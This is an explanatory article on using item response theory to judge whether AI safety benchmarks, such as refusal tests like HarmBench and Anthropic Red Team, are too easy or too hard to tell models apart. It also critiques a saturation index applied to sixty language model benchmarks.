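# Safety benchmarks whose items are too easy or too hard to tell AI models apart

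## How item difficulty decides what a benchmark can show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare their results. Each one with its own score is called an item. Safety benchmarks test a model's conduct and the dangers it might pose. Some contain harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. Others contain harmless requests that look harmful, or questions on biology and computer security where a high score is a warning sign. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that the results feed into leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

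The usual score is the percentage of items that a model passes. It leaves out which items those were, and for comparing models that matters a great deal. Suppose three models take a benchmark of six items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 4 |
| Model B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 3 |
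| Model C | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 2 |

The whole ranking comes from items 3 and 4. Without the other four, the totals would be 2, 1 and 0, in the same order and with the same gaps. An item that every model passes adds one point to every total, and an item that every model fails adds nothing, so neither changes the differences between totals. Statisticians express the spread of responses to an item as its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass. The variance is largest when half of the models pass and zero when all or none do. An item on which every model in the comparison gets the same result is therefore called a zero-variance item.

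Adding many items that every model passes also makes real differences look small. With a hundred of them added, the three models' scores become 98.1%, 97.2% and 96.2%. A reader who sees only these scores would probably call the models equivalent, although model A passed both of the items that separate them and model C passed neither.

Models near a benchmark's ceiling pass nearly all of its items, and models near its floor fail nearly all of them. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer reliably distinguish them, and researchers have devised a formal index of saturation. Most real items are less clear-cut than those in the table. An item that 180 of 190 models pass separates the other ten from the rest, but it is nearly useless for comparing two models in the top half. Handling such items requires a graded account of how hard each one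 is for different models.

That account comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each item. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, trace it to Frederic Lord's doctoral thesis, published in 1952. Lord started from the observation that a pupil scores lower on a harder test even though the pupil's ability has not changed. Birnbaum added the logistic formulas in 1957 and 1958, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler version in 1960, and Lord (1980), in *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*, set out its uses for working testers. Machine learning researchers adopted IRT late. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item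 Response Theory in Machine Learning*, treated 128 classifiers as the test-takers and individual data points as the items. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained crowds of a thousand neural networks to serve as test-takers. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted IRT to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 11,873 items in its development set. In the same year, Vania and colleagues, in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 29 language datasets to find which could still separate strong models, and judged several well-known ones saturated.

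### The two-parameter model

The version that most work on AI benchmarks uses gives the probability P that a model passes an item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The model's ability is θ (theta). The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability, and the slope at θ = b is a/4.

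Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) works through an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 0.5. A test-taker with ability θ = −3 passes it with probability 0.12, and one with θ = +3 passes with probability 0.73. The curve is shallow, so weak test-takers pass fairly often. If a is raised to 1, these probabilities become 0.02 and 0.88. As a increases without limit, the curve approaches a vertical step at b. An item with that curve separates test-takers just below b from those just above it without error, but Baker notes that it does not distinguish among those above b or among those below it.

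On a safety test, "ability" may be a tendency rather than a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues generally count a refusal as the correct response to a harmful request, so a high θ means a model that refuses a lot. For a benchmark of harmless requests they count an answer as correct, so a high θ means a model that rarely refuses them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to bioweapons and scores right answers as unsafe, so a model with high "safety ability" on that test is one that gets the biology wrong. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the meaning of "difficult" depends on which response counts as correct.

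Setting a = 1 for every item gives the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It is easier to fit, but it assumes that all items separate models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. They used likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether letting a vary between items improves the fit by more than chance would. The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

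A third parameter, c, allows for guessing: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). On a question with four options, a model with no idea of the answer still passes about a quarter of the time. Variance alone can therefore mislead. If twenty models guess blindly at such a question, about five will pass, and the item's variance of 0.19 will look healthy even though it comes entirely from luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left the guessing term out because it improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, and by only one of their two criteria. Spagliardi and colleagues also use the two-parameter form, which is harder to defend for the two of their six benchmarks that are multiple-choice.

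Variance in models' results on an item can also be misleading. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deliberately scrambled 10% of a toy dataset of 200 data points, and exactly those points had negative discrimination, meaning that weak classifiers got them right more often than strong ones did. Such items look useful because models' results on them differ, but counting them in the score rewards the weaker models.

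All of these formulas give each model a single θ per benchmark, which assumes that one trait drives its responses. Hambleton and Jones call this a strong assumption, less likely to hold in real data than the looser assumptions of older test theory. It seems doubtful for safety, since a model may refuse a direct harmful request and still follow an instruction hidden in a document. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own analysis. The points below about difficulty apply to a given benchmark to the extent that the assumption holds for it.

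### How much one item adds

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much a single item narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In general it is the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P). The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), so the expression reduces to

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at P = 0.5, when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. If a model has a 99.75% chance of passing, a pass is expected and barely changes the estimate of its ability. If the chance is 50%, either a pass or a fail changes the estimate more.

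If an item has a = 1.5, its information for a model at the item's level is I = 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. For a model four units above the item, P = σ(6) = 0.9975 and I = 0.0056. The information is the same for a model four units below, because failing an item that is much too hard is as predictable as passing one that is much too easy. About a hundred items this mismatched therefore give as much information as one matched item.

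Information from separate items adds up, provided that the responses are independent once ability is fixed. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimated ability, is

SE = 1/√(ΣI)

where Σ stands for the sum over all the items. To bring the standard error down to 0.2, a tester needs a total information of 25. With matched items at a = 1.5 that takes 45 items. With items four units away it takes about 4,500, which is more than most safety benchmarks contain.

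Information grows with the square of the discrimination a, but a higher a also increases the information lost when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability. The table lists the information from one item at three levels of discrimination and four distances between the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

| Discrimination | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
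| a = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.0056 |
| a = 3 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.022 | 0.00006 |

For models whose ability matches its difficulty, the most discriminating item provides as much information as 36 of the least discriminating. For models four units away, it provides almost none, while the least discriminating item still provides a little. Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between bandwidth and fidelity, because an item can measure a narrow range of ability well or a wide range badly. A benchmark full of highly discriminating items therefore measures one generation of models precisely but may quite suddenly stop telling models apart in the next.

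Test designers have long chosen item difficulty according to who takes the test and what the tester wants to know. Hambleton and Jones advise using items of medium difficulty within a narrow range to distinguish among all test takers, and hard items to pick a few scholarship winners. Adaptive testing follows the same logic by choosing each item based on the model's previous answers. Zero-variance items cannot rank the models that took them, but this does not matter if the tester only wants to know whether every model meets some minimum.

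### An average of 50% from items that measure almost nothing

A benchmark can be poorly matched to models that average 50% on it, even though a matched item is one that a model passes half the time. Suppose two models, one at θ = −0.5 and one at θ = +0.5, take 100 items with a = 1.5, half of them very easy (b = −4) and half very hard (b = +4). The same two models then take 100 items that all have b = 0.

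| | Expected score, θ = −0.5 | Expected score, θ = +0.5 | Gap in items | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items at b = −4, 50 at b = +4 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.4 | 1.18 |
| 100 items at b = 0 | 32% | 68% | 36 | 0.14 |

On the split benchmark, the two models' expected scores differ by less than half an item, while chance alone moves the difference by about 0.8 of an item, twice the real gap. There is a slightly better than even chance that both models pass all fifty easy items and fail all fifty hard ones, and then no analysis of their identical answers can tell them apart. On the benchmark with every item at b = 0, the real gap is 36 items and chance moves the difference by only six or seven. Both benchmarks average 50% across the two models, so an average score near 50% does not prove that a benchmark is informative.

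A benchmark that looks saturated can also be more informative than one that doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 90 items at b = −4 and ten at b = 0. The same two models now score about 93% and 97%, which looks like saturation. Yet this benchmark carries seven to eight times as much information about them as the split benchmark, whose 50% score looked reassuring. Nearly all of that information comes from the ten items at b = 0.

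Rodriguez and colleagues make a related point with a thought experiment about leaderboards that fail despite "normal looking" accuracies. A third of the questions are easy (difficulties from 0 to 1), a third are medium (2 to 3) and a third are hard (6 to 7). The current leader has an ability of 4. They argue that a challenger will not reliably overtake the leader until its own ability passes 6, because no questions have difficulties between 3 and 6. That threshold is too strict if taken literally. If every question has a discrimination of 1, a challenger with an ability of 5 would be expected to score about 70% against the leader's 62%, and a few hundred questions would be enough to show the difference. With more sharply discriminating questions, the benchmark could barely separate models with abilities between 3 and 6. The leader's score, 62% in the first case and closer to two thirds in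 the second, would not reveal that the benchmark lacks questions near the leader's ability.

Each item's pass rate would show the problem, because on the split benchmark every rate would be close to 0% or 100%. Outsiders often cannot check this, because it requires every model's response to every item, and Rodriguez and colleagues observe that often only a leaderboard's organizers have those responses.

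### Why an item that all models pass has no measurable difficulty

IRT cannot estimate how easy an item is if every model passes it. Researchers fit IRT by finding the values of a and b that make the observed responses as probable as possible. If thirty models all pass an item, the probability of that result is the product of thirty values of P, each of which rises as b falls. Setting b = −10 therefore fits the data better than b = −5, and b = −20 fits better still, so there is no best value and the estimate falls towards minus infinity. If all thirty models fail the item, the estimate rises towards plus infinity. The data can show only that the item's difficulty is well below, or well above, the ability of the models that took it.

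Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this behaviour and a similar one in the discrimination parameter, a. If an item divides the cohort perfectly, so that every model above some level passes and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimate of a grows without limit. Both problems are more likely in small cohorts.

Most researchers respond by deleting unanimous items before fitting anything, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with a variance of 0.01 or less when building their shortened tests. Their benchmarks each had at most 82 models, so this rule removes only unanimous items, because even one differing response among 82 gives a variance of 0.012. The alternative is to use a Bayesian prior, an assumption made in advance about which difficulties are plausible. A prior keeps the difficulty estimate finite, but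 for a unanimous item the estimate depends far more on the prior than on the responses.

Nearly unanimous items are not deleted, but their estimates are unreliable. If one model in thirty fails an item, its estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on which model that was and on whether it failed by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort into two random halves, fitted each half separately, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked those items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept on average only 28% of their apparent discrimination; on HarmBench, a similar set, they kept 38%. With suitable priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Part of an item's apparent discrimination is therefore luck, even with a cohort of up to 192 models. Hambleton and Jones say that IRT usually requires more than 500 test-takers,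 but some of the safety fits by Spagliardi and colleagues use 29 models.

### Difficulty depends on the cohort

If we add a weaker fourth model, D, to the table of six items and it fails item 1, item 1 no longer has zero variance. It now separates D from the other models, although its wording hasn't changed. The number of items in a benchmark that carry no information therefore depends on which models are tested, and any figure for it that omits the models is incomplete.

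A standard selling point of IRT is that item parameters are what Baker calls group invariant. A weak group with abilities from −3 to −1 and a strong group with abilities from +1 to +3 should yield the same curve for an item, in his example b = −0.39 and a = 1.27, though the item's plain pass rate might be 30% in one group and 80% in another. Spagliardi and colleagues seem to contradict this when they warn that their parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and not intrinsic to the items. Both statements are correct, because Baker's holds only if the formula fits, the item measures the same trait in both groups, and the test suits both populations. Baker adds that estimates will vary from sample to sample even then.

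Each condition is doubtful for AI models, and there is also a practical obstacle. Two groups can yield the same curve for an item only if each covers a part of it where the curve is still rising. If thirty models all have an ability of θ = +3, all thirty will pass Baker's item about two-thirds of the time. When they do, the item's difficulty can't be estimated from their results, even though it has a true value in theory.

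The scale also depends on the cohort. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, which puts zero near the average model of their cohort. If the benchmark with all its items at b = 0 is given to a new cohort of models four units stronger, a new fit on the same convention will place the items near b = −4. The information per item for the average model then drops from 0.56 to 0.0056, even though the items are the same. One system's estimated ability thus depends on the abilities of the other systems, a circularity that the slides of a 2024 tutorial, *Item Response Theory for NLP*, list among the critical problems of applying IRT to AI.

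A shift of the scale would be easy to correct if items kept their order of difficulty. Lalor and colleagues tested whether that order is the same for people and machines. A thousand crowd workers and a thousand neural networks answered the same items from two language tasks, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about the sentiment of film reviews. When the researchers split the human answers in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 on both tasks. Between people and machines the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.50, depending on the task and the type of network. The more complex of the two network types agreed better with people. The networks were small by later standards, and the researchers had deliberately weakened them with mislabelled training data, so the exact figures should not be applied to current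 models. Still, it is risky to judge by eye which safety items will be hard, because an item that people find difficult may be one that every model passes.

For the same reason, a calibration eventually goes out of date. In a post accompanying their paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that future models will require their own calibration. Items that separated one cohort of models well may not separate the next, and the only way to find out is to collect new responses.

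## A study of saturation across sixty benchmarks

Item-level results are seldom public, so anyone checking many benchmarks for saturation has to work from total scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) devised an index that measures saturation from these scores and applied it to sixty language model benchmarks. The study appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

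In the study, a benchmark counts as saturated only if its best score is near the ceiling and its top models are statistically alike. If the top models are alike but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. In slides that share the paper's title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in model design.

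Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of the definition of saturation because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

### How the index works

The calculation starts with the gap s₁ − s₅, where s₁ is the best model's score on a leaderboard and s₅ is the fifth best, both written as fractions. The three scores in between are not used.

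Part of any gap is luck. For a score s on n independent items, the textbook standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" size, n^0.5, so that 1,000 items count as about 32 and 10,000 items count as 100. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5)

Dividing the gap by this number gives R, the gap measured in standard errors. The saturation index is

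S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. The researchers sort the results into five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and the fifth scores 93%. The gap is 0.02. The two variance terms are 0.0475 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) and taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.060. R is therefore 0.34 and the index is 0.89, near the top of the "high" category. Changing only the exponent on the number of items from 0.5 to 1, so that all 1,000 count fully, shrinks the standard error to 0.011, raises R to 1.88 and lowers the index to 0.03, which is "low".

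### What the exponent does to the results

Akhtar and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.5 to keep test size from dominating the result. Discounting the number of items has some justification, since items in a benchmark often resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry less information than a thousand independent ones, and leaderboards add noise through differences in prompts and scoring. But the square root is a very heavy discount. Under the textbook formula, a benchmark needs about 1,080 items to distinguish scores of 95% and 93% at the usual 95% confidence level, while with the square root it needs about 1.2 million.

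The paper includes worked results for five benchmarks. Counting every item amounts to raising the default index to the power √n, so readers can easily calculate how each result would change.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index with n^0.5 | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
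| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.0001 (very low) |

The five benchmarks stay in the same order, but all of them change category. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity check on all sixty benchmarks, in which the ranking stayed similar but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category. The index is therefore reasonable for judging whether one benchmark is more compressed at the top than another, but poor for counting saturated benchmarks, because the count depends on where the category boundaries fall.

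The categories also don't match the paper's own significance test well. That test treats the top models as alike when the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02. The "high" category starts at an index of 0.7, which requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. A benchmark can therefore be in the "low" category even though its first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable by the researchers' criterion. This happens with Humanity's Last Exam, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as retaining strong discriminative power, although its gap of 11.4 points is only 1.23 of their standard errors. If every item were counted, the gap would be 8.7 standard errors and their description would be right.

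Even with a better exponent, the formula would still wrongly treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same items. Suppose that in the 95% and 93% example the fifth model failed the same fifty items as the leader, plus twenty more. The leader then did better on twenty items and worse on none. Accounting for the pairing gives a standard error of 0.0044, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors, far more than luck would be likely to produce. If the two models failed largely different items, the gap could well be luck. The total scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires item-level results.

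### No term for the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but their formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, has the highest index of the five at 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation rather than completion of the task. Their total of saturated benchmarks therefore includes both stagnation and scores near the true ceiling, which their definition separates, and they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

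Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, suggests that some plateaus below 100% may be permanent. On this account, the highest achievable score on a task depends on how fully the prompt determines the right output. An arithmetic problem fully determines its answer, but a request for a short story doesn't, because readers differ in what they like and no model can remove that disagreement. Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks of four types and plotted it against each benchmark's best score. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, had also levelled off well short of a perfect score.

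The pattern is suggestive, but data from a single point in time cannot show whether scores have stopped rising permanently or only temporarily. Low top scores in writing could also come from graders who rarely give full marks, and faulty items can cap scores even on a benchmark with a well-defined task. The plot does show that benchmarks with a high index can have very different top scores, so the index is best read alongside the top score.

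### What the sixty benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers had released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each selected benchmark.

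Twenty-nine of the sixty benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The researchers also tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher saturation among the 44 English-only benchmarks, but they were 16 months older on average than the 16 multilingual ones |
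| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-written benchmarks did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age; synthetic ones showed little saturation but were recent |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open-ended) |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | A modest rise with age, not statistically significant; no significant link with citations once age was controlled for |
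| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference (14 templated, 46 not) |

Saturation increases with age less than the paper's abstract implies. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose only from 0.51 to 0.60. The figure for newer benchmarks is perhaps more useful, since it means that more than two in five had lost most of the spread between top scores within two years of release.

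When Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the properties together in one regression, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression had an R² of 0.88, but a regression with many terms can fit sixty benchmarks closely and still be unable to predict the result for a new one.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. Scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.97 on 100 items, 0.89 on 1,000 and 0.70 on 10,000, even if the models and how well the items separate them stay the same. More items do reduce the effect of luck, but only if the new items separate models. If the makers of the 1,000-item benchmark added 9,000 items that every model passes, the scores would become 99.5% and 99.3%, and the index would rise from 0.89 to 0.97. If the index counted every item fully, it would rise only from 0.03 to 0.035, which is sensible because the added items do not separate the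 models.

In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel present the results on private test sets, open-ended answers, multilingual questions and popularity as busted myths. "Not shown to help" would be fairer, particularly for private test sets. The February 2026 preprint included eight private benchmarks, and the ICML version included only four. Even with eight, chance typically shifts the difference in saturation rates between private and public benchmarks by about 19 percentage points. If keeping test sets private halved the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, a comparison this small would probably fail to detect it.

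Benchmark makers hide test questions to stop models from learning the answers in training, which would inflate their scores. A private benchmark can prevent that and still saturate because models become good at the task. The result therefore gives benchmark makers no reason to publish their questions.

The finding about expert-written benchmarks is more encouraging. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, were both still unsaturated after years of use when the researchers collected their data. But experts may simply write harder questions, and the study did not separate the effect of difficulty from that of expert authorship. The researchers recorded the best score at each benchmark's release, which indicates its starting difficulty, but did not list it among the predictors in their regression. That score was 6.9% for the mathematics problems behind MATH-500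 and 38.8% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The study offers a method for measuring saturation and a warning that safety benchmarks may saturate too, but its figure of 29 in 60 is weak evidence of how often tests of refusal or dangerous knowledge do. The study covers general language benchmarks that developers often report, and only one of the sixty, AIR-Bench, is clearly a safety test. AIR-Bench draws its risk categories from government regulations and company policies.

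### A simpler screen with a lower count

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) covered far more safety tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They gave 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, to 53 models. The models with published weights ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models alike. Rankings are meaningless if the models' scores barely differ, so they first removed saturated benchmarks. They excluded any benchmark where the gap between the top model's score and the median model's score was less than 5% of the range of possible scores.

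Only four of the 56 failed. DecodingTrust Stereotype tests whether models agree with stereotypes, CIVICS covers contested social values, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions, and IMDB asks whether film reviews are positive or negative. A fairer count would add four benchmarks on which Desai and colleagues stopped collecting data early because of saturation: RealToxicityPrompts, SALAD-Bench, BOLD and WorldValuesBench. They also dropped saturated parts of four benchmarks they kept, including the harmless prompts in WildGuard, which check for unnecessary refusals.

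Even with the early exclusions, eight of sixty is about 13%, far below the 48% that Akhtar and colleagues found. Most of the difference probably comes from which models were compared. The screen compares the best of 53 models, some of them very small, with the 27th, while the index compares the best model on a public leaderboard with the fifth best. If five leading models all score about 99% on a benchmark and the median model scores 85%, the benchmark easily passes the screen but still cannot rank the leaders.

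Desai and colleagues wanted to correlate rankings of the whole group, and a wide spread of scores is enough for that. A developer choosing between two leading models needs items that separate those two. The lower figure therefore shows that most of these benchmarks can tell strong models from weak ones, but not whether they can tell strong models from each other.

Like the index, the screen does not account for how close scores are to the maximum, so a benchmark on which every model scores 40% would also count as saturated. It also does not account for test size. Desai and colleagues had only 30 items from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in their sample. With so few items, a gap of 0.05 amounts to one and a half items, and a benchmark can pass the screen by luck alone.

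### When a saturated benchmark is good news

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined capability, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the benchmark is too small, too shallow or too noisy to show differences that still exist.

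The index gives the same value whether high scores come from mastery or contamination. On MATH-500, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, but the researchers' records list contamination as a known issue, meaning that some models may have seen the problems in training. Testing whether these models can do competition mathematics would require new problems.

Cases like this may be common, since 40 of the sixty benchmarks had documented quality problems. Those 40 were also more saturated than the rest, but they were about 20 months older on average, so the quality problems may not be the cause. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capabilities is settled. They think regulation that relies on fixed lists of benchmarks is particularly dangerous, because officials often cannot update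 the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

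## Refusal benchmarks on which most models score near 100 per cent

Akhtar and colleagues hardly covered refusal tests, but researchers can study them item by item. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models uses its HELM leaderboards to publish dozens of models' results on every item of four refusal benchmarks.

### What the four benchmarks ask

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests involving severe harms such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests on subjects including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Anthropic Red Team has about 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They come from red teaming conversations, in which people deliberately tried to get harmful replies out of a model. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 narrow risk categories.

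Another language model, the judge, reads each reply and grades how safe it is. The judge can give intermediate grades, for instance to a reply that declines the request but includes some of what the user wanted.

HELM's versions of these benchmarks are probably easier than the originals, which may partly explain the near-perfect scores. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, an entry in the lab's database of item-level results, HELM sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 methods of attack to the requests. HELM also uses a different judge. The lab's entry on *Anthropic Red Team* describes a similar change. The original dataset records people attacking twelve versions of Anthropic's models. HELM reuses those transcripts as fixed prompts, so the attacks no longer adapt to the model's replies, and their wording suits the weaknesses of models from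 2022.

### How many models reach the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues used HELM's results for the four refusal benchmarks. They also ran two multiple-choice tests themselves on 29 models, in a day and for about $100: SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety, and the biology part of WMDP, on which wrong answers count as safe. They reduced every result to pass or fail, and a reply on the refusal benchmarks passed only if the judge gave it the highest safety grade. They then fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately.

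| Benchmark | Models | Items | Models above 95% | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 67 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 19 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | some | 0.46 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | none | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | none | 0.93 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | none | 0.97 |

On Anthropic Red Team, 87% of the models fail fewer than 5% of 1,000 items. Fewer models do that well on HarmBench, where three quarters fail at least 5% of 400 items.

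No model scores above 95% on AIR-Bench, but its requests are not necessarily harder to recognize as harmful. Its categories reflect the rules of many governments and companies, so a model that follows its own developer's policy may fail items based on a government's or another company's. The strict pass mark also lowers scores on any benchmark where the judge often gives intermediate grades.

The last column of the table is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. The peak information of an item with discrimination a is a²/4, so when discriminations vary widely, a few items can provide most of the information. If the discriminations followed a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), the most discriminating tenth of the items would account for about 64% of the total peak information on WMDP and about 34% on SimpleSafetyTests.

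Spagliardi and colleagues interpret a low spread in item discrimination as a sign that the items contribute about equally, but a low spread can also arise when nearly all models pass most items. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the full table of responses, and they report that nearly all models handle most of the items in SimpleSafetyTests safely. When every model passes an item, the responses provide little information about its discrimination, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior and is much the same for all such items. A benchmark with many of these items will therefore appear to have uniform discriminations. This would also explain why careful selection of items still beat random selection on SimpleSafetyTests, which would be odd if its items were equally useful.

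### Whether IRT recovers hidden differences

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory (IRT) can still distinguish models that all score near 100%. Their main example is the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where the 67 models scoring above 95% have estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. They write that scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look similarly safe, although models with those scores can differ by nearly five standard units of ability.

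The two scores, 95.7% and 99.9%, are far apart. On 1,000 items, they correspond to 43 failures and one failure. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. Reporting failure rates (4.3% and 0.1%) instead of pass rates is enough to show the difference without item response theory (IRT).

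Much of the large gap in ability between models comes from the shape of the logistic curve. In the simplest case, where every item has the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, a model's ability is its log-odds of passing plus a constant. The log-odds are ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the model's score as a fraction.

| Scores on 1,000 items | Gap in items | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 250 | 1.1 |
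| 95.7% and 99.9% | 42 | 3.8 |
| 99.7% and 99.9% | 2 | 1.1 |

This scale magnifies chance differences as well as real ones. If two equally safe models have four failures between them, a split of three to one or four to none is more likely than an even split. In log-odds, the gap between three failures and one is as large as the gap between scores of 50% and 75%, which is a difference of 250 items. The standard errors of the ability estimates also grow near the ceiling, so a gap between two estimates means little without their standard errors.

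The term "standard units" is misleading too. The researchers assumed that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, only about 12% of models would have abilities above 1.19, but in the results at least 87% are at or above that level. A unit is therefore the standard deviation of an assumed curve that does not describe these models well. This is probably because the researchers assumed the same bell curve for item difficulties. Since only the difference between ability and difficulty (θ − b) matters, the fit can account for easy items either by lowering their difficulties or by raising the models' abilities. With 1,000 items and only 77 models, raising the abilities departs less from the assumptions overall.

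The prior also limits the highest estimates. With this prior, the best estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ at which

Σa(x − P) = θ

where x is 1 for an item that the model passed and 0 for one that it failed, and P is the predicted chance of passing. At θ = 6.06, the predictions therefore include more failures than actually occurred. If the discriminations are around 1.5, the excess is about four failures. Without the prior the estimate would be higher still, and for a model with no failures it would have no upper limit. Stanford AIMS Lab met this problem in its own analysis of HarmBench, where one of 81 models had the same result on all 400 items.

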